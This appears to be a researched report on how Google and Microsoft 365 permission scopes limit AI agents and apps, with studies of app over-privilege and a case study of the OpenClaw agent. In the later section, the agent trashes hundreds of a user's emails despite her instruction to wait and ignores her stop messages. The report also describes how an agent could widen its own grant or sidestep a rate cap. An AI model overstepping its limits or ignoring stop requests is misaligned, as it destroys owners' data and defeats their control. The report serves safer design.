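Microsoft expects some apps to combine broad and narrow permissions, such as permission to read all mail and permission to send from only a few mailboxes. Combining them is a problem when the narrow permission was supposed to replace the broad one. Redmond (2026), in *Granular Graph Permissions Pose Questions for M365 Tenants*, similarly argues that apps across Microsoft 365 generally accumulate permissions over time, and that Microsoft's newer, finer permissions help only if administrators use them to replace the broader ones.

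The association could avoid application permissions by giving the agent its own user account. Staff would share the three mailboxes with that account, and the agent would use the delegated permission Mail.ReadWrite.Shared. It could then reach those three mailboxes and its own. But if a manager connected the agent through their own account, it could reach the manager's mailbox and everything colleagues had shared with the manager.

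### Sites, lists and files

SharePoint, the document service in Microsoft 365, organises files into sites, which contain document libraries and lists. OneDrive holds each user's own files. For both services, Microsoft offers "Selected" permissions, which limit an app to the places someone has chosen for it. Sites.Selected applies to sites, and three others, including Files.SelectedOperations.Selected, apply to lists, list items, and files or folders. All four come in delegated and application versions.

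A Selected permission gives no access by itself. Suppose the housing association's agent needs a folder of standard letters to write its drafts. An administrator first approves Files.SelectedOperations.Selected for the agent in Entra ID. Someone who controls the site then assigns the agent a role on that folder. The roles are "read", "write", "owner" and "fullcontrol", and "read" is enough here. The agent must then send a token that includes the permission. If any of these steps is missing, SharePoint refuses the request.

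This arrangement has two advantages over Google's drive.file. The "read" role prevents the agent from rewriting or deleting the letters, whereas drive.file always includes editing. Access to a folder also covers all the files in it, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *How to Use Scoped Graph Permissions to Access SharePoint Files* (2026), so staff don't have to select each letter separately.

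Microsoft's method of limiting an app to particular sites or files is also harder to use than Google's. A Google user clicks on a file in a window, but with Microsoft, someone with enough authority over the site must send a request to Graph. To assign an app to a whole site this way, the caller needs Sites.FullControl.All, which covers every site in the organisation. An organisation that let the agent arrange its own access to sites would have to give it that permission, making the narrow assignments pointless. Assigning a role on a single file also separates the file's permissions from those of its folder, and Microsoft limits the number of such exceptions.

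This may lead administrators to grant access to whole sites. According to the technical blog michev.info, an app with a role on a site can reach every item in it and in any sites below it. A "Selected" permission can therefore cover anything from one letter to a department's entire archive.

Apps have to support the finer permissions too. In Fivetran's *SharePoint* support thread, a customer had set up file-level access for Fivetran, a service that copies data between systems, but its connector didn't support it. Fivetran said it would consider adding support based on customer demand and technical feasibility. Without that support, a customer has to grant broader access or do without the connector.

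Broad permissions override narrow ones in SharePoint as well, because SharePoint accepts any permission in the app's token. If the agent's token also contains Files.Read.All as an application permission, the agent can read every file, even though its role covers only the folder of letters.

Other permissions may have a similar effect, though their names make it less obvious. Nayak (2025), in *How does Files.SelectedOperations.Selected Application permission scope work for graph API*, described an app that, as expected, could open one OneDrive file only after receiving a role on it, but could download files from SharePoint sites without any such role. The app also held Group.Read.All, which is a plausible cause because many SharePoint sites belong to groups, but Nayak's report alone doesn't establish this.

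With delegated access, SharePoint checks both the app's permissions and the user's, and allows only actions that both permit. An employee who can't open the personnel site can't reach it through an agent, even if the agent has a role on that site.

### One team or one chat

For Teams, the chat and meeting service, Microsoft uses a third arrangement called resource-specific consent. An authorised user approves an app for one team or chat, and the app gets no access to the others. *Lost in Permissions*, a 2026 survey of Microsoft 365 apps by Longo, Verna and colleagues, gives the example of someone who owns two teams and approves an app for only one.

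At the housing association, the head of repairs could let an agent summarise the repairs team's messages each Friday. The agent couldn't read the personnel team's messages, even if the head of repairs belonged to that team too. This leaves the decision to someone who knows what the conversations contain, which a central administrator often doesn't. This kind of permission covers only some Microsoft 365 data, mainly in Teams. A mailbox owner can't use it to give an assistant access to just one mail folder.

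### Moving consent from users to administrators

Until 2025, employees could often give an outside app delegated permission to edit or delete documents in every site they could reach, because Microsoft didn't require an administrator's approval for that permission. They could therefore expose colleagues' documents as well as their own.

Topedia Blog's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions* lists 36 delegated permissions that users can no longer approve for third-party apps by default. Microsoft introduced these restrictions in three stages. The first, in August 2025, covered four permissions for files and sites. Microsoft's *MC1097272* (2025), a notice to administrators, gave "overexposure" of an organisation's content as the reason for this stage. The second, in November 2025, added 24 permissions for mail, calendars, Teams chats and meetings.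 The third, in June 2026, added eight for contacts, tasks and lists of relevant people.

The rules apply to organisations that let Microsoft manage their consent settings, which is the default for new ones, but not to those with their own policies. Users can still connect several popular mail programs, including Apple Mail and Thunderbird.

The change prevents employees from giving a new assistant access to their whole mailbox on their own. An administrator has to review the request first, and may refuse it or ask the developer for something narrower. But the permissions themselves are as broad as before. Because an administrator can approve an app for all users at once, a careless approval may now expose more data than a single employee could have. Microsoft also left existing approvals in place, so an assistant that an employee connected in spring 2025 can still have its old access.

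By default, Microsoft lets employees approve an app that sends mail in their name, because Mail.Send isn't on its list of permissions that users can't approve. They can't approve an app that only reads the subject lines of their messages. Like Google's sensitivity categories, the rule mainly limits what data apps can see, and does less to stop an agent from writing to the wrong person.

Employees have to wait for an administrator's approval, and how long depends on the organisation. According to Microsoft's *MC1163922* (2025), they have a built-in way to request it only if the organisation has set up a workflow. The notice also says that an app needs approval again when it requests new or broader permissions. An assistant that starts by reading calendars and later needs to change them may have to wait twice, so its developer has a reason to request both permissions at the start.

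An administrator's approval doesn't always give employees access to an app. LoanOfficer AI Tech (2026) reported in *End users cannot authenticate to third-party app despite admin consent being granted* that a client's administrator had approved its app for calendars and email, but the client's employees still couldn't use it.

Redmond (2025), in *Microsoft to Block Users Granting Third-Party App Access to User Sites*, thinks that one-time approval by an administrator "is no hardship". That is fair for an established app whose needs rarely change, if the organisation answers requests promptly, but it is less convincing for agents, which may need new permissions for each new task.

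Microsoft has since tried to speed up approvals. In March 2026, it announced in *MC1245636* that AI Administrators, who manage an organisation's agents, would be able to approve many permissions for apps and agents, citing "operational bottlenecks" as a reason. Asböck (2026), in *Permission update for the AI Administrator role in Entra ID*, reported in September that the role could now approve delegated permissions for the whole organisation. More people can therefore approve an assistant that acts for its users, but a background agent that requests access to all 400 mailboxes through Graph still needs approval from a more senior administrator.

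## What Microsoft 365 apps ask for, and why requests are broad

Before approving an app for a whole organisation, an administrator might want to know whether similar apps ask for the same permissions. Longo and colleagues compared 1,069 Microsoft 365 apps in this way and found that 139 (13 per cent) had an unusual set of permissions for their purpose. One was a desk-booking app that could delete any chat message in the organisation. Others were unusual because they asked for less than similar apps did.

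### Collecting the permission lists

In September 2025, Microsoft's Marketplace listed 8,232 add-ins. It described what they did but not their full permissions, which become visible only after someone installs the app. Longo and colleagues therefore created a test organisation and wrote a program that installed apps, accepted the consent prompts and recorded the permissions. This worked for only 432 apps. Others failed to install, required registration with the developer or requested no permissions. The researchers also added apps from the Teams and SharePoint stores, and 285 from their university, where more than 35,000 people use Microsoft 365.

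Removing duplicates, doubtful matches, and descriptions that were very short or not in English left 1,069 apps. These aren't a random sample, so the share of unusual apps in the whole Marketplace could be quite different. Customers may not see what permissions an app requests before they install it. For example, people can install the Wikipedia app through Word, Teams or the Marketplace, but only Teams shows them anything about its permissions first.

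Each app requested between 1 and 32 permissions. Nearly half requested User.Read, which lets an app read the signed-in user's profile. Apps with similar purposes often requested very different numbers of permissions. Almost 40 per cent of the AI translation apps requested a single permission, while others with similar functions requested 10 to 20.

### Comparing apps with similar purposes

A project management system needs more permissions than a birthday reminder, so the number of permissions alone is weak evidence that an app asks for too many. Longo and colleagues used software to group the apps by the meaning of their descriptions. This produced 24 groups, from file management, with 122 apps, to legal assistants, with 12.

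Within each group, the researchers recorded which permissions each app requested and ran three standard programs for finding outliers. The first draws a boundary around most of the apps. The second looks for apps with fewer close neighbours than the apps around them. The third repeatedly splits the group at random and picks out the apps that end up alone soonest. An app counted as unusual only if all three programs flagged it.

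To tune the programs, the researchers altered a fifth of the apps in each group by removing common permissions and adding rare ones. The programs flagged 61 to 91 per cent of the altered apps, but also 31 to 39 per cent of the unaltered ones. Some of those unaltered apps may actually have been unusual, but a flag from one program would still have been weak evidence, which is a good reason to require all three to agree.

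Longo and colleagues also scored each permission from 0 to 1 to show what made an app stand out. For a permission that the app requests, the formula amounts to

score = log(1/p) / log(N)

where N is the number of apps in the group and p is the share of them that request the permission. For a permission that the app doesn't request, 1 − p replaces p. In a group of 59 apps, a permission that only one app requests scores 1. If two apps request it, the score is 0.83, and if 17 do, it is about 0.3. The score measures only how rare a permission is, so permission to delete every file would score low if enough similar apps requested it.

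### What the unusual apps could do

The researchers then checked whether unusual permissions were also risky. They gave GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, the descriptions and permissions of the most and least unusual apps in each group. The model mostly judged the least unusual apps' permissions to be safe and consistent with their descriptions, and the most unusual apps' permissions to be consistent but risky.

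The usual problem was therefore that apps requested broader access than they needed. Mindomo, a mind-mapping app, needs somewhere to save its mind maps, but it requests Files.ReadWrite.All. Longo and colleagues point out that this permission covers every file in the organisation, though that is true only when it is granted as an application permission.

They also examined eight of the flagged apps by hand.

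| App | Purpose | What made it stand out | Longo and colleagues' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacation Tracker | Staff leave | Can change every employee's calendar, and mailbox settings | Excessive |
| Seismic for Outlook | Sales material and meetings | Can read the organisation's whole directory | Not justified by its purpose |
| monday.com | Project management | Can read and change how every user signs in | Questionable |
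| Officely | Desk booking | Can delete any chat message and add people to any chat | Excessive |
| Podio | Custom workflows | Can change files and contacts | Broad, but fits its purpose |
| TeamOrgChart | Organisation charts | Has only five basic sign-in permissions | Too few for its purpose |
| Brochesia | Remote technical help | Can create and delete channels, but only in the team that installed it | A narrow type of permission that few apps use |
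| Vizerto | AI answers to business questions | Can send messages and read some details, but only in particular chats and teams | Appropriate |

Longo and colleagues count six of the eight as having permissions that seem excessive or hard to justify, but their descriptions support that for only four. They are also inconsistent about monday.com. Their text describes a permission to change users' sign-in methods, but their results table lists only a permission to read them.

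These permissions would matter more if a model chose the actions. If someone asked an agent with Officely's permissions to "clear out the desk chat" and the model picked the wrong chat, the agent could delete messages between people who had never used the app.

### Why "unusual" doesn't mean "over-privileged"

TeamOrgChart was unusual because it requested too little access, and Brochesia and Vizerto because they used resource-specific consent, which limits an app to one team or chat. An administrator who rejected every flagged app would reject some apps from the most careful developers.

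This method also won't flag apps that ask for too much if every app in their group does the same. Their descriptions present HubSpot and Applauz as notification tools, but both ask to read Teams conversations. They were still among the least unusual apps because many other notification apps make the same request.

The scores can also draw attention to the wrong permission. Vacation Tracker's permission to change every employee's calendar scored only 0.30, which means about 17 of the 59 apps in its group request a permission with that name. Perhaps few of them hold it as an application permission, but the score doesn't appear to account for permission type. An administrator who relied on the scores would investigate the mailbox settings permission first, because it scored 1.

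Longo and colleagues didn't observe which permissions the apps used, so the share of apps with more permissions than they need could be higher or lower than 13 per cent. They recommend the method for deciding which apps to examine first, and it seems useful for that.

### Scopes too coarse for the task

To measure over-privilege, *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) compared what 62 apps that use Google accounts request with what they need. It found that 50 of them (81 per cent) requested more than they needed. The researchers judged each app's needs mainly from its description, and a closer look at 11 apps supported their judgements. For example, Zotero's tool for Google Docs requests permission to read, change and delete every file in the user's Drive, but its source code only reads and edits citations in particular documents.

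Some developers had no narrower option. Uber's travel feature looks for flight confirmations so that it can offer a ride on arrival. No Gmail scope covers only flight confirmations, so Uber requests access to all the user's mail. Such access can far exceed what an app needs. Li and colleagues had student programmers write filters for several tasks, including extracting receipts from email. When the researchers tried the filters on 500 of their own emails, the filters kept an average of 96 per cent of the messages from the app.

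There is direct evidence that coarse scopes lead to broad requests, but they don't explain every broad request. Notability, a note-taking app, requests access to a user's whole Google Drive to back up its notes. According to Li and colleagues, it needs only its own files, which the drive.file scope provides. Doodle, a scheduling service, retrieves the titles and descriptions of calendar events but displays only when the user is free. Google has a free/busy scope for showing availability. Coarse scopes also don't explain why monday.com would need access to everyone's sign-in methods.

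### One connector for many tasks

An assistant's developer doesn't know whether a user will ask for a summary, a reply or a tidier inbox, so the connector often requests permission for all three. Writer's *Gmail connector*, part of a business agent, requests seven scopes, including full access to Gmail. Administrators can turn off individual tools, but Writer warns that users must still grant all seven scopes. Even if an organisation turns off every tool except search, the token still allows the mailbox to be permanently deleted.

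OpenAI's ChatGPT requests gmail.modify and calendar.events, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026). Someone who only wants summaries of their mail must therefore let ChatGPT send email and move messages to the trash. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells users to choose "Select all" on Google's consent screen. Users can connect fewer Google services, but must approve every permission for those they choose. Organisations have more control, since OpenAI says ChatGPT requests only the scopes needed for the actions their administrators have enabled.

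Mistral AI's *Google*, a guide to the Google connectors for its assistant Vibe, gives a reason for each scope. Vibe requests gmail.modify because it can label messages, which the scopes for reading and drafting don't allow. For Drive, it combines read access to all files with drive.file, so it can search everything but change only files that it created or that the user opened with it. The reason for requesting full calendar access is weaker. Mistral AI explains that Vibe couldn't create or delete events with read-only access, but calendar.events would allow that without letting Vibe share or delete whole calendars. Vibe also lists the user's calendars, but Google has a separate scope for that.

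Developers of these connectors request permissions for everything their products can already do. It is harder to establish whether developers also request permissions for features they haven't built yet. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controlling agents, lists "anticipating future needs" among the reasons for broad requests, but this claim is not based on measurement.

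Anthropic, for example, may have requested permission to send email before its assistant Claude could do so. Fyxer, which sells its own email assistant, noted that Claude could only draft mail, although Google's consent screen already mentioned sending. Anthropic added sending in August 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*. But the consent screen would have mentioned sending even if Anthropic had wanted only drafts, because gmail.compose covers both.

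### Losing users at another consent screen

Nylas explains that if a developer adds a scope later, existing users have to go through Google's consent screen again. In June 2026, OpenAI added actions for Drive, Google Meet and a Google database service that required new scopes. Existing connections stayed in place, but people who tried the new actions could get errors until they reconnected or an administrator approved the scopes. OpenAI also warns that some connections fail before ChatGPT receives information about which scope Google has blocked.

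The inconvenience is therefore well documented, but neither company says how many users give up. It is reasonable to infer, though unconfirmed, that developers request everything at the start to avoid losing users later.

Broad requests can lose users too. Li and colleagues showed 100 people in the United States either an app's ordinary request or a narrower one. When Zoom asked for access to calendars, 42.5 per cent of those shown the ordinary request said they were unlikely to agree, compared with 12 per cent of those shown the narrower one. That share was 56 per cent lower with the narrower request for Uber and 78 per cent lower for Notability. The narrower requests also explained how the data would be filtered, which may have reassured people. Participants only said what they would do, and someone in a hurry to join a meeting might click "allow" on either screen.

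Google also tells developers that users more readily grant limited, clearly described scopes. Nylas says more users agree if an app waits to request permission to send until they first click "send", but it gives no figures. A developer who requests everything at once avoids a second consent screen but may lose more users at the first.

### Sample code and defaults

Developers often start from an example, which can include more permissions than their app needs. Nylas advises developers to request the smallest set of scopes that works, but its sample request on the same page, for an app that reads and sends mail, also includes calendar.events. A developer who copied it would get permission to change the user's calendar and might never notice.

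Default settings can have the same effect. EmailEngine's *Gmail API Scopes Reference* includes read-only presets, but the product defaults to gmail.modify. Anthropic explains in a setup guide for its team assistant that leaving the "Scopes" field empty selects "cloud-platform", a broad scope for Google's cloud computing services that doesn't give access to anyone's mailbox.

These examples show that broad defaults exist, but it is unknown how many apps are over-privileged because their developers copied a sample or kept a default. This cause, too, is therefore partly inferred.

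### A review that costs the same for reading and writing

Google reviews apps before they can request its more sensitive scopes from the general public. According to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions*, checking an app's name, logo and website takes two or three working days. For "sensitive" scopes, such as gmail.send, Google also checks that the app uses the data appropriately and requests no more than it needs, which takes about ten working days. For "restricted" scopes, such as gmail.readonly, the review takes about six weeks.

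Google's *Restricted scope verification* also requires a security assessment if an app with restricted scopes can access the data from or through a server, as most online assistants do. An independent assessor approved by Google tests whether the developer can keep the data secure and delete it on request, but not whether a model will send the wrong email or delete the wrong file. The developer must repeat the assessment at least every 12 months.

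Developers pay the assessor, not Google. When the requirement was new, GMass complained about the prices in *My feelings on Google's $15,000-$75,000 OAuth verification process and security assessment*. Small developers now report much lower prices. Inbox Dog, a small Gmail service, put its cost at about $550 a year. Temple (2026), in the developer forum thread *CASA Assessment*, expected to pay at least $675 per app. Another contributor suggested looking for a way to use only sensitive scopes and so avoid the assessment. The cost can therefore encourage developers to ask for less, if that moves them into a lower class.

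Google lists both gmail.readonly and gmail.modify as restricted, so an app that already reads mail stays in the same class if it requests write access. Read-only and full access to Drive are also restricted, but no Calendar scope is. The table compares four changes a developer might make before the first review, assuming the data passes through a server.

| The app already has | The developer adds | Change of class | Extra review |
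|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.send | gmail.readonly | Sensitive to restricted | About six weeks instead of ten working days, and a yearly assessment |
| gmail.readonly | gmail.modify | None, both restricted | An explanation and a demonstration; no published surcharge |
| drive.file | drive.readonly | Non-sensitive to restricted | The restricted review and a yearly assessment |
| drive.readonly | Full Drive access | None, both restricted | An explanation and a demonstration; no published surcharge |

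The developer of an app that already reads the whole mailbox therefore seems to pay little or nothing more for permission to send mail and move it to the trash. The assessor might charge more for a more complicated app. Google also sets the level of assessment by the sensitivity of the data, the number of users and "internal risk indicators", which it doesn't explain. Nylas says read-only access often gets a lighter review, but offers no evidence.

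If a developer adds a restricted scope after the assessment, the app may need another assessment, so waiting can cost more than requesting the scope early. A developer who expects to offer archiving next year therefore has a financial reason to build a simple version of it now and request gmail.modify from the start. This motive is inferred from Google's rules, and developers may not actually reason this way. Mistral AI, at least, didn't request full Drive access, although its other scopes already put it in the restricted class.

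Google's review sets some limits. Developers must explain why narrower scopes wouldn't be enough and show in a video how the app uses each scope it requests. If an app only sends mail, Google rejects full Gmail access and makes the developer switch to gmail.send. But a developer can justify gmail.modify with one working feature, even if most users never use that feature.

Google does not require the review for personal projects, tests or apps that only one organisation uses. Writer requires each customer to register its own Gmail app, so a company that registers it for internal use can give the connector full access without justifying it to Google.

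### Google's own summarising step

Workspace Studio is Google's tool for building automated flows from ready-made steps, such as "when I get an email" followed by "summarize". Google says flows use "only the minimum permissions required to perform each individual action", and publishes a table of the scopes for each step. In that table, "Summarize", "Extract", "Decide" and five other AI steps share one entry, which lists full access to Drive, Docs and Sheets as well as permission to search the organisation's data.

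A step that only summarises a file doesn't need permission to delete every file in the user's Drive. The drive.readonly scope would let it read them all. Google most likely chose one set of scopes for all eight steps, including "Create with Gemini", which may need to write files. That would be another case of one connector serving many tasks, but this too is an inference. The entry is also incomplete, because it covers "Recap unread emails" but lists no Gmail scope.

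Other steps have narrower permissions. "Draft a reply" uses the scopes for reading and composing, and "Archive (or delete)" uses gmail.modify rather than full access. But "Get sheet contents" lists a scope that also allows editing, although the step only has to read a spreadsheet.

The model behind "Summarize" may have no tool for deleting files, in which case a mistaken summary would not damage the Drive. That protection would come from Studio's software rather than from the permissions granted. Administrators can remove Drive access from flows while leaving Gmail access in place. Google designed both the scopes and the product, so another company's coarse scopes don't explain the broad access.

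### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons not to want an assistant to stop at every new permission. If someone asks it to write a reply to their landlord based on last year's lease, the assistant may need to search the mailbox, open a document and save a draft. Three consent screens would make that slower than doing the job by hand. An agent that works overnight can't ask for permission because the user isn't there to grant it.

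More requests may not lead to better decisions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that users may approve even a narrow request without reading it. In their survey, at least nine in ten people understood that the ordinary requests gave full access to their data, but the researchers had asked them to look at the screen and then questioned them about it. Sharma and colleagues pointed out that, outside a survey, people who get many requests stop reading them.

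Several companies therefore request broad access once and have their software ask the user before the assistant does anything important. Vibe asks the user to approve every change unless they have authorised that kind of action in advance. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* says that, by default, Claude asks before sending mail or sharing files, although organisations can let their members turn this off. Users learn much more from a prompt that shows the recipient and the text than from a consent screen that mentions "sending email".

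The argument about interruptions is weaker for an assistant that already asks before every email. It could also send the user to Google's consent screen once, before the first email, and people who never send mail through it would never have to grant permission to send. The user would usually be there to respond to the consent screen. Li and colleagues found that 43 of their 62 apps needed data only during setup or when the user did something, while the other 19 worked on a schedule.

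The developers' case for broad permissions is more convincing for reading than for sending or deleting. An assistant often can't know which old message matters until it has searched for it, so asking permission to read each one would defeat the purpose of the search. An owner who connects an assistant to get summaries can decide whether to allow deletion when they first ask it to delete something.

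## The inbox an agent emptied in February 2026

Summer Yue asked an AI agent to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and it removed hundreds of them before she could stop it. Yue is the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. Her post about the incident had close to 10 million views, according to Ahmed (2026) in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. To make suggestions, the agent only needed permission to read her emails, but it could also remove them.

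### From a test inbox to a real one

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as designed to take the initiative on the owner's behalf. Yue ran it on a Mac mini. For weeks she used it on what she called her "toy inbox", and it worked well enough there that she came to trust it.

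Yue then moved OpenClaw to her much larger personal inbox. It was already archiving old messages in some of her other accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue says she told it to check this inbox too and "suggest what you would archive or delete", adding "don't action until I tell you to".

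Yue's screenshots show the agent then using gog, a program that controls Google accounts through typed commands. One command searched the inbox for up to 20 messages. Another included a comment describing a "nuclear option" to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" apart from messages on a list to keep. A further comment described looping until everything old was gone. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 and by 6:03 had sent two more messages telling it to stop, but the commands continued. It stopped only after she ran to the Mac mini and ended every process there.

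Yue blames compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary. She thinks the large inbox triggered this and the summary left out her instruction to wait. If so, her weeks of testing could not have revealed the problem, because the toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Panaversity's *Connecting Google Workspace*, a course on setting up such agents, sensibly recommends starting with a test account and switching to the real one once comfortable, but this is roughly what Yue did.

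The reason her messages had no effect is less clear. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told her OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* also reports that OpenClaw's documentation lists stop commands, including "that's enough". Each of Yue's messages contained other words, so OpenClaw may have passed them to the model as ordinary text, or held them until the model finished its current work. Users are unlikely to remember the exact wording while an agent is deleting their mail.

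Nearly all of this account comes from Yue. Her posts are the only source for the weeks of testing, the original instruction and how she ended the run. Screenshots support her description of the commands and the ignored messages, but she published those too. CoClaw notes that no session logs, full transcript or developers' investigation are public. There is little reason to think she invented an embarrassing story, but nobody has confirmed her explanation that compaction was the cause.

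### In the trash, or gone for good

Retellings often made the loss sound worse than the evidence supports. Ahmed quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling a conference that the agent "deleted her entire inbox". *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, refers to data loss.

The agent probably moved the messages to the trash or archived them. The comment in its command used the word "trash". When Yue questioned it afterwards, it replied that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails", as quoted by Landymore in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*. A model's description of its own actions can be wrong, but this one agrees with the screenshots.

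Yue could therefore probably have recovered everything until late March, when the 30-day limit given in Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages* ran out. Archived messages stay in the account, but they might have been harder to find because they would have been mixed with any mail she had archived herself. She doesn't appear to have said whether she recovered anything.

The number of messages is also uncertain. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports more than 200 but cites only Yue's posts and screenshots. The agent's reply mentioned only "hundreds".

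Yue doesn't seem to have published the scopes she granted. The agent could move received mail to the trash, so it must have had either gmail.modify or full access, and the gog program could have been set up with either. Gog's documentation from January 2026, gogcli, appears to list full access for Gmail, but according to its instructions from the middle of that year, permanent deletion needs an additional, broader scope. The default may have narrowed in between, and Yue's version isn't known.

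### The same commands under four grants

The table assumes that the agent makes the same mistake each time and tries to remove the same few hundred messages. "Drafts only" means gmail.compose together with gmail.readonly, because an agent with gmail.compose alone couldn't have read the inbox.

| Grant | What happens to the received messages | What Yue loses | What she can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
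| Read-only | Gmail refuses to archive or trash them | Nothing | Nothing needs recovering |
| Drafts only | Gmail refuses to archive or trash them | No received mail, but any unfinished drafts the agent deletes | None of those drafts |
| gmail.modify | The agent archives some and trashes others | Nothing at first, then whatever is still in the trash after 30 days | Trashed mail for 30 days, archived mail at any time |
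| Full access, if the agent uses the trash | The same as with gmail.modify | The same | The same |
| Full access, if the agent deletes permanently | They disappear immediately | All of them | Only copies kept outside the mailbox |

With the read-only grant, the agent's attempts to remove mail would have failed with error messages, and Yue's inbox would have stayed intact. The agent would still have ignored her instruction, and she might still have had to run to the Mac mini to stop it looping.

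Yue could have given the agent read-only access to this account while letting it keep archiving mail in her others. The January version of gog had a "--readonly" option, and its user authorises each Google account separately. The option sets nearly the same limit as the instruction "don't action until I tell you to", but Google's server enforces it.

The option has this effect only if it applies when the owner authorises the account. The September documentation (gogcli, 2026) also shows "--readonly" in front of individual commands, but an agent that writes the commands can omit it from the next one.

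The drafts-only grant would have protected the received mail equally well, but it would also have let the agent send email, which Yue hadn't asked for. The screenshots show no sign that the agent tried to. In Microsoft 365, permission to save drafts would not have prevented the accident, because that permission, Mail.ReadWrite, also allows deletion.

With full access, the result would have depended on which command the model issued. A single bulk deletion request, of the kind Nylas engineer Muhammad describes, could have permanently deleted everything the agent removed that evening. If Yue did grant full access, she was lucky that the agent used the trash. A developer can rule out permanent deletion by never requesting the full-access scope. For example, gmcli, another command-line mail program, requests only gmail.modify.

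The protection is weaker if the agent can widen its own grant. When a stored grant doesn't allow permanent deletion, gog displays the command for requesting the broader scope, and an agent that types commands could run it. Google would then show a consent screen, which normally requires a person, but an agent that also controls a browser where the owner is signed in might be able to click "Allow". It isn't known whether Yue's agent could do this. Keeping the owner's signed-in browser on a different computer would prevent it.

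### A slower agent, and a way to cut it off

A cap on how many messages an agent can change per minute would have given Yue more time. Suppose the agent had run for five minutes before she reached the Mac mini. With a cap of ten messages a minute, it would have removed at most 50.

That helps only if somebody is watching. Over an eight-hour night, the same cap allows 4,800 changes. A limit on the total works better for an unattended agent. For example, the agent might have to wait for the owner's approval after changing 25 messages, so the damage stops at 25 even if the owner doesn't look until the next morning.

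Gmail's scopes include no such caps. Google limits how many requests a program can make, but Nylas reports that a single request can trash or permanently delete up to 1,000 messages, and that it uses 50 units of the program's quota however many messages it covers. Yue's agent searched for up to 20 messages at a time, but there was no limit on how often it could repeat the search.

Someone would therefore have to build the cap into software between the agent and Gmail. That software should hold the token on a computer the agent can't control. If the token were on the Mac mini, the agent could use it from another program to bypass the cap.

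A cap also slows down work the owner wants done. Clearing 10,000 newsletters at ten a minute would take nearly 17 hours. That may be acceptable for a job that can run overnight, but less so for someone who wants it finished the same morning.

Yue could also have tried to revoke the agent's access from her phone, since Google lets account owners do this in their account settings from any device with a browser. Her stop messages depended on OpenClaw to act on them, but Google would have handled the revocation. Once it took effect, Gmail would have rejected every further command from the agent, even with OpenClaw still running.

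Revoking the agent's access might not have saved many messages that evening. Yue would have had to find the right settings page and app, and the change might have taken a little while to apply, so she may have reached the Mac mini just as quickly. If she had been on a train, though, revocation could have stopped the agent hours earlier. It also lasts longer than ending the processes. Because gog is designed to renew its access tokens indefinitely, a restarted agent has the same permissions as before, but after revocation it would need a new approval.

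### Whether the lost instruction was the real fault

Many readers thought Yue's mistake was to put an important rule in the chat, where compaction could remove it. Tom's Hardware notes that rules in a MEMORY.md file effectively survive compaction. CoClaw similarly argues that safety depends on whether a system keeps the instructions that made its access acceptable. On this view, Yue did nothing wrong by granting permission to delete, since she meant it to apply only after she approved the list, and the software should have preserved that condition.

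This is a fair criticism of OpenClaw. If Yue is right about compaction, a permanent copy of her rule might well have prevented the accident, and she could have kept the convenience of a single grant. TechBriefly reports that other users had already complained of losing days of an agent's context without warning.

The lost rule doesn't explain why the agent continued after Yue told it to stop. Those messages came after the compaction, so it could not have removed them. The model may never have received them, or it may have received them and continued. In either case, remembering the original rule better would not have fixed this problem.

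Yue was also unsure of the cause. In a follow-up post quoted by Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in OpenClaw's files but thought she might have missed one.

The agent's own explanation fits poorly with Yue's. When she asked whether it remembered the rule, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to the Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. The reply might mean the instruction had survived compaction, but it is weak evidence either way, because Yue had just repeated the rule in her question and a model can easily agree that it remembers something it has just read.

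A read-only grant would have protected the mail under any of these explanations. After the accident, the agent wrote a new rule into its memory that it must show a plan and get approval before acting. Even if that rule survives the next compaction, it is only an instruction, which the agent could fail to follow.

The objection is strongest when the owner wants mail deleted. The agent or another program then needs permission to delete, and that permission covers wanted mail as well as unwanted.

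### Proposing under one grant, deleting under another

Yue had split the job of shrinking her inbox into two steps. The agent would make suggestions, and deletion would wait for her approval. A read-only agent could have done the first step, because only deletion required permission to change mail.

IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, suggests that OpenClaw users add external controls, such as a workflow that requires a person to approve certain actions. Several products already separate reviewing from deleting. In Anthropic's *Clean up promotional emails*, Claude lists marketing messages in the owner's browser for review before anything is deleted in bulk. An add-on published on OpenClaw's hub tells users to scan for their biggest senders first, then run a separate command to trash messages.

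These workflows make a mistake less likely, but the same program can have permission to delete email throughout. The basic permissions for OpenClaw's add-on cover reading, changing and deleting, so the program can already delete email during the scan. If the model skipped the review, Gmail would still carry out the deletions.

A safer version gives each stage its own grant:

1. The agent reads the inbox with a read-only token and produces a list of messages to remove, identified by the unique number that Gmail assigns to each one.
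2. A small conventional program, with no model in it, looks up those numbers and shows the owner the sender, subject and date of each message.
3. The owner crosses out anything worth keeping and approves the rest.
4. The program moves exactly those messages to the trash, using a separate token with gmail.modify, and saves a record of what it moved.

Listing message numbers matters because a search can match different messages later. If the owner approves "everything from the letting agency" on Monday, a tenancy agreement that arrives on Tuesday could go to the trash with the rest. The program should also get the subject lines from Gmail rather than from the agent, which might describe a message wrongly.

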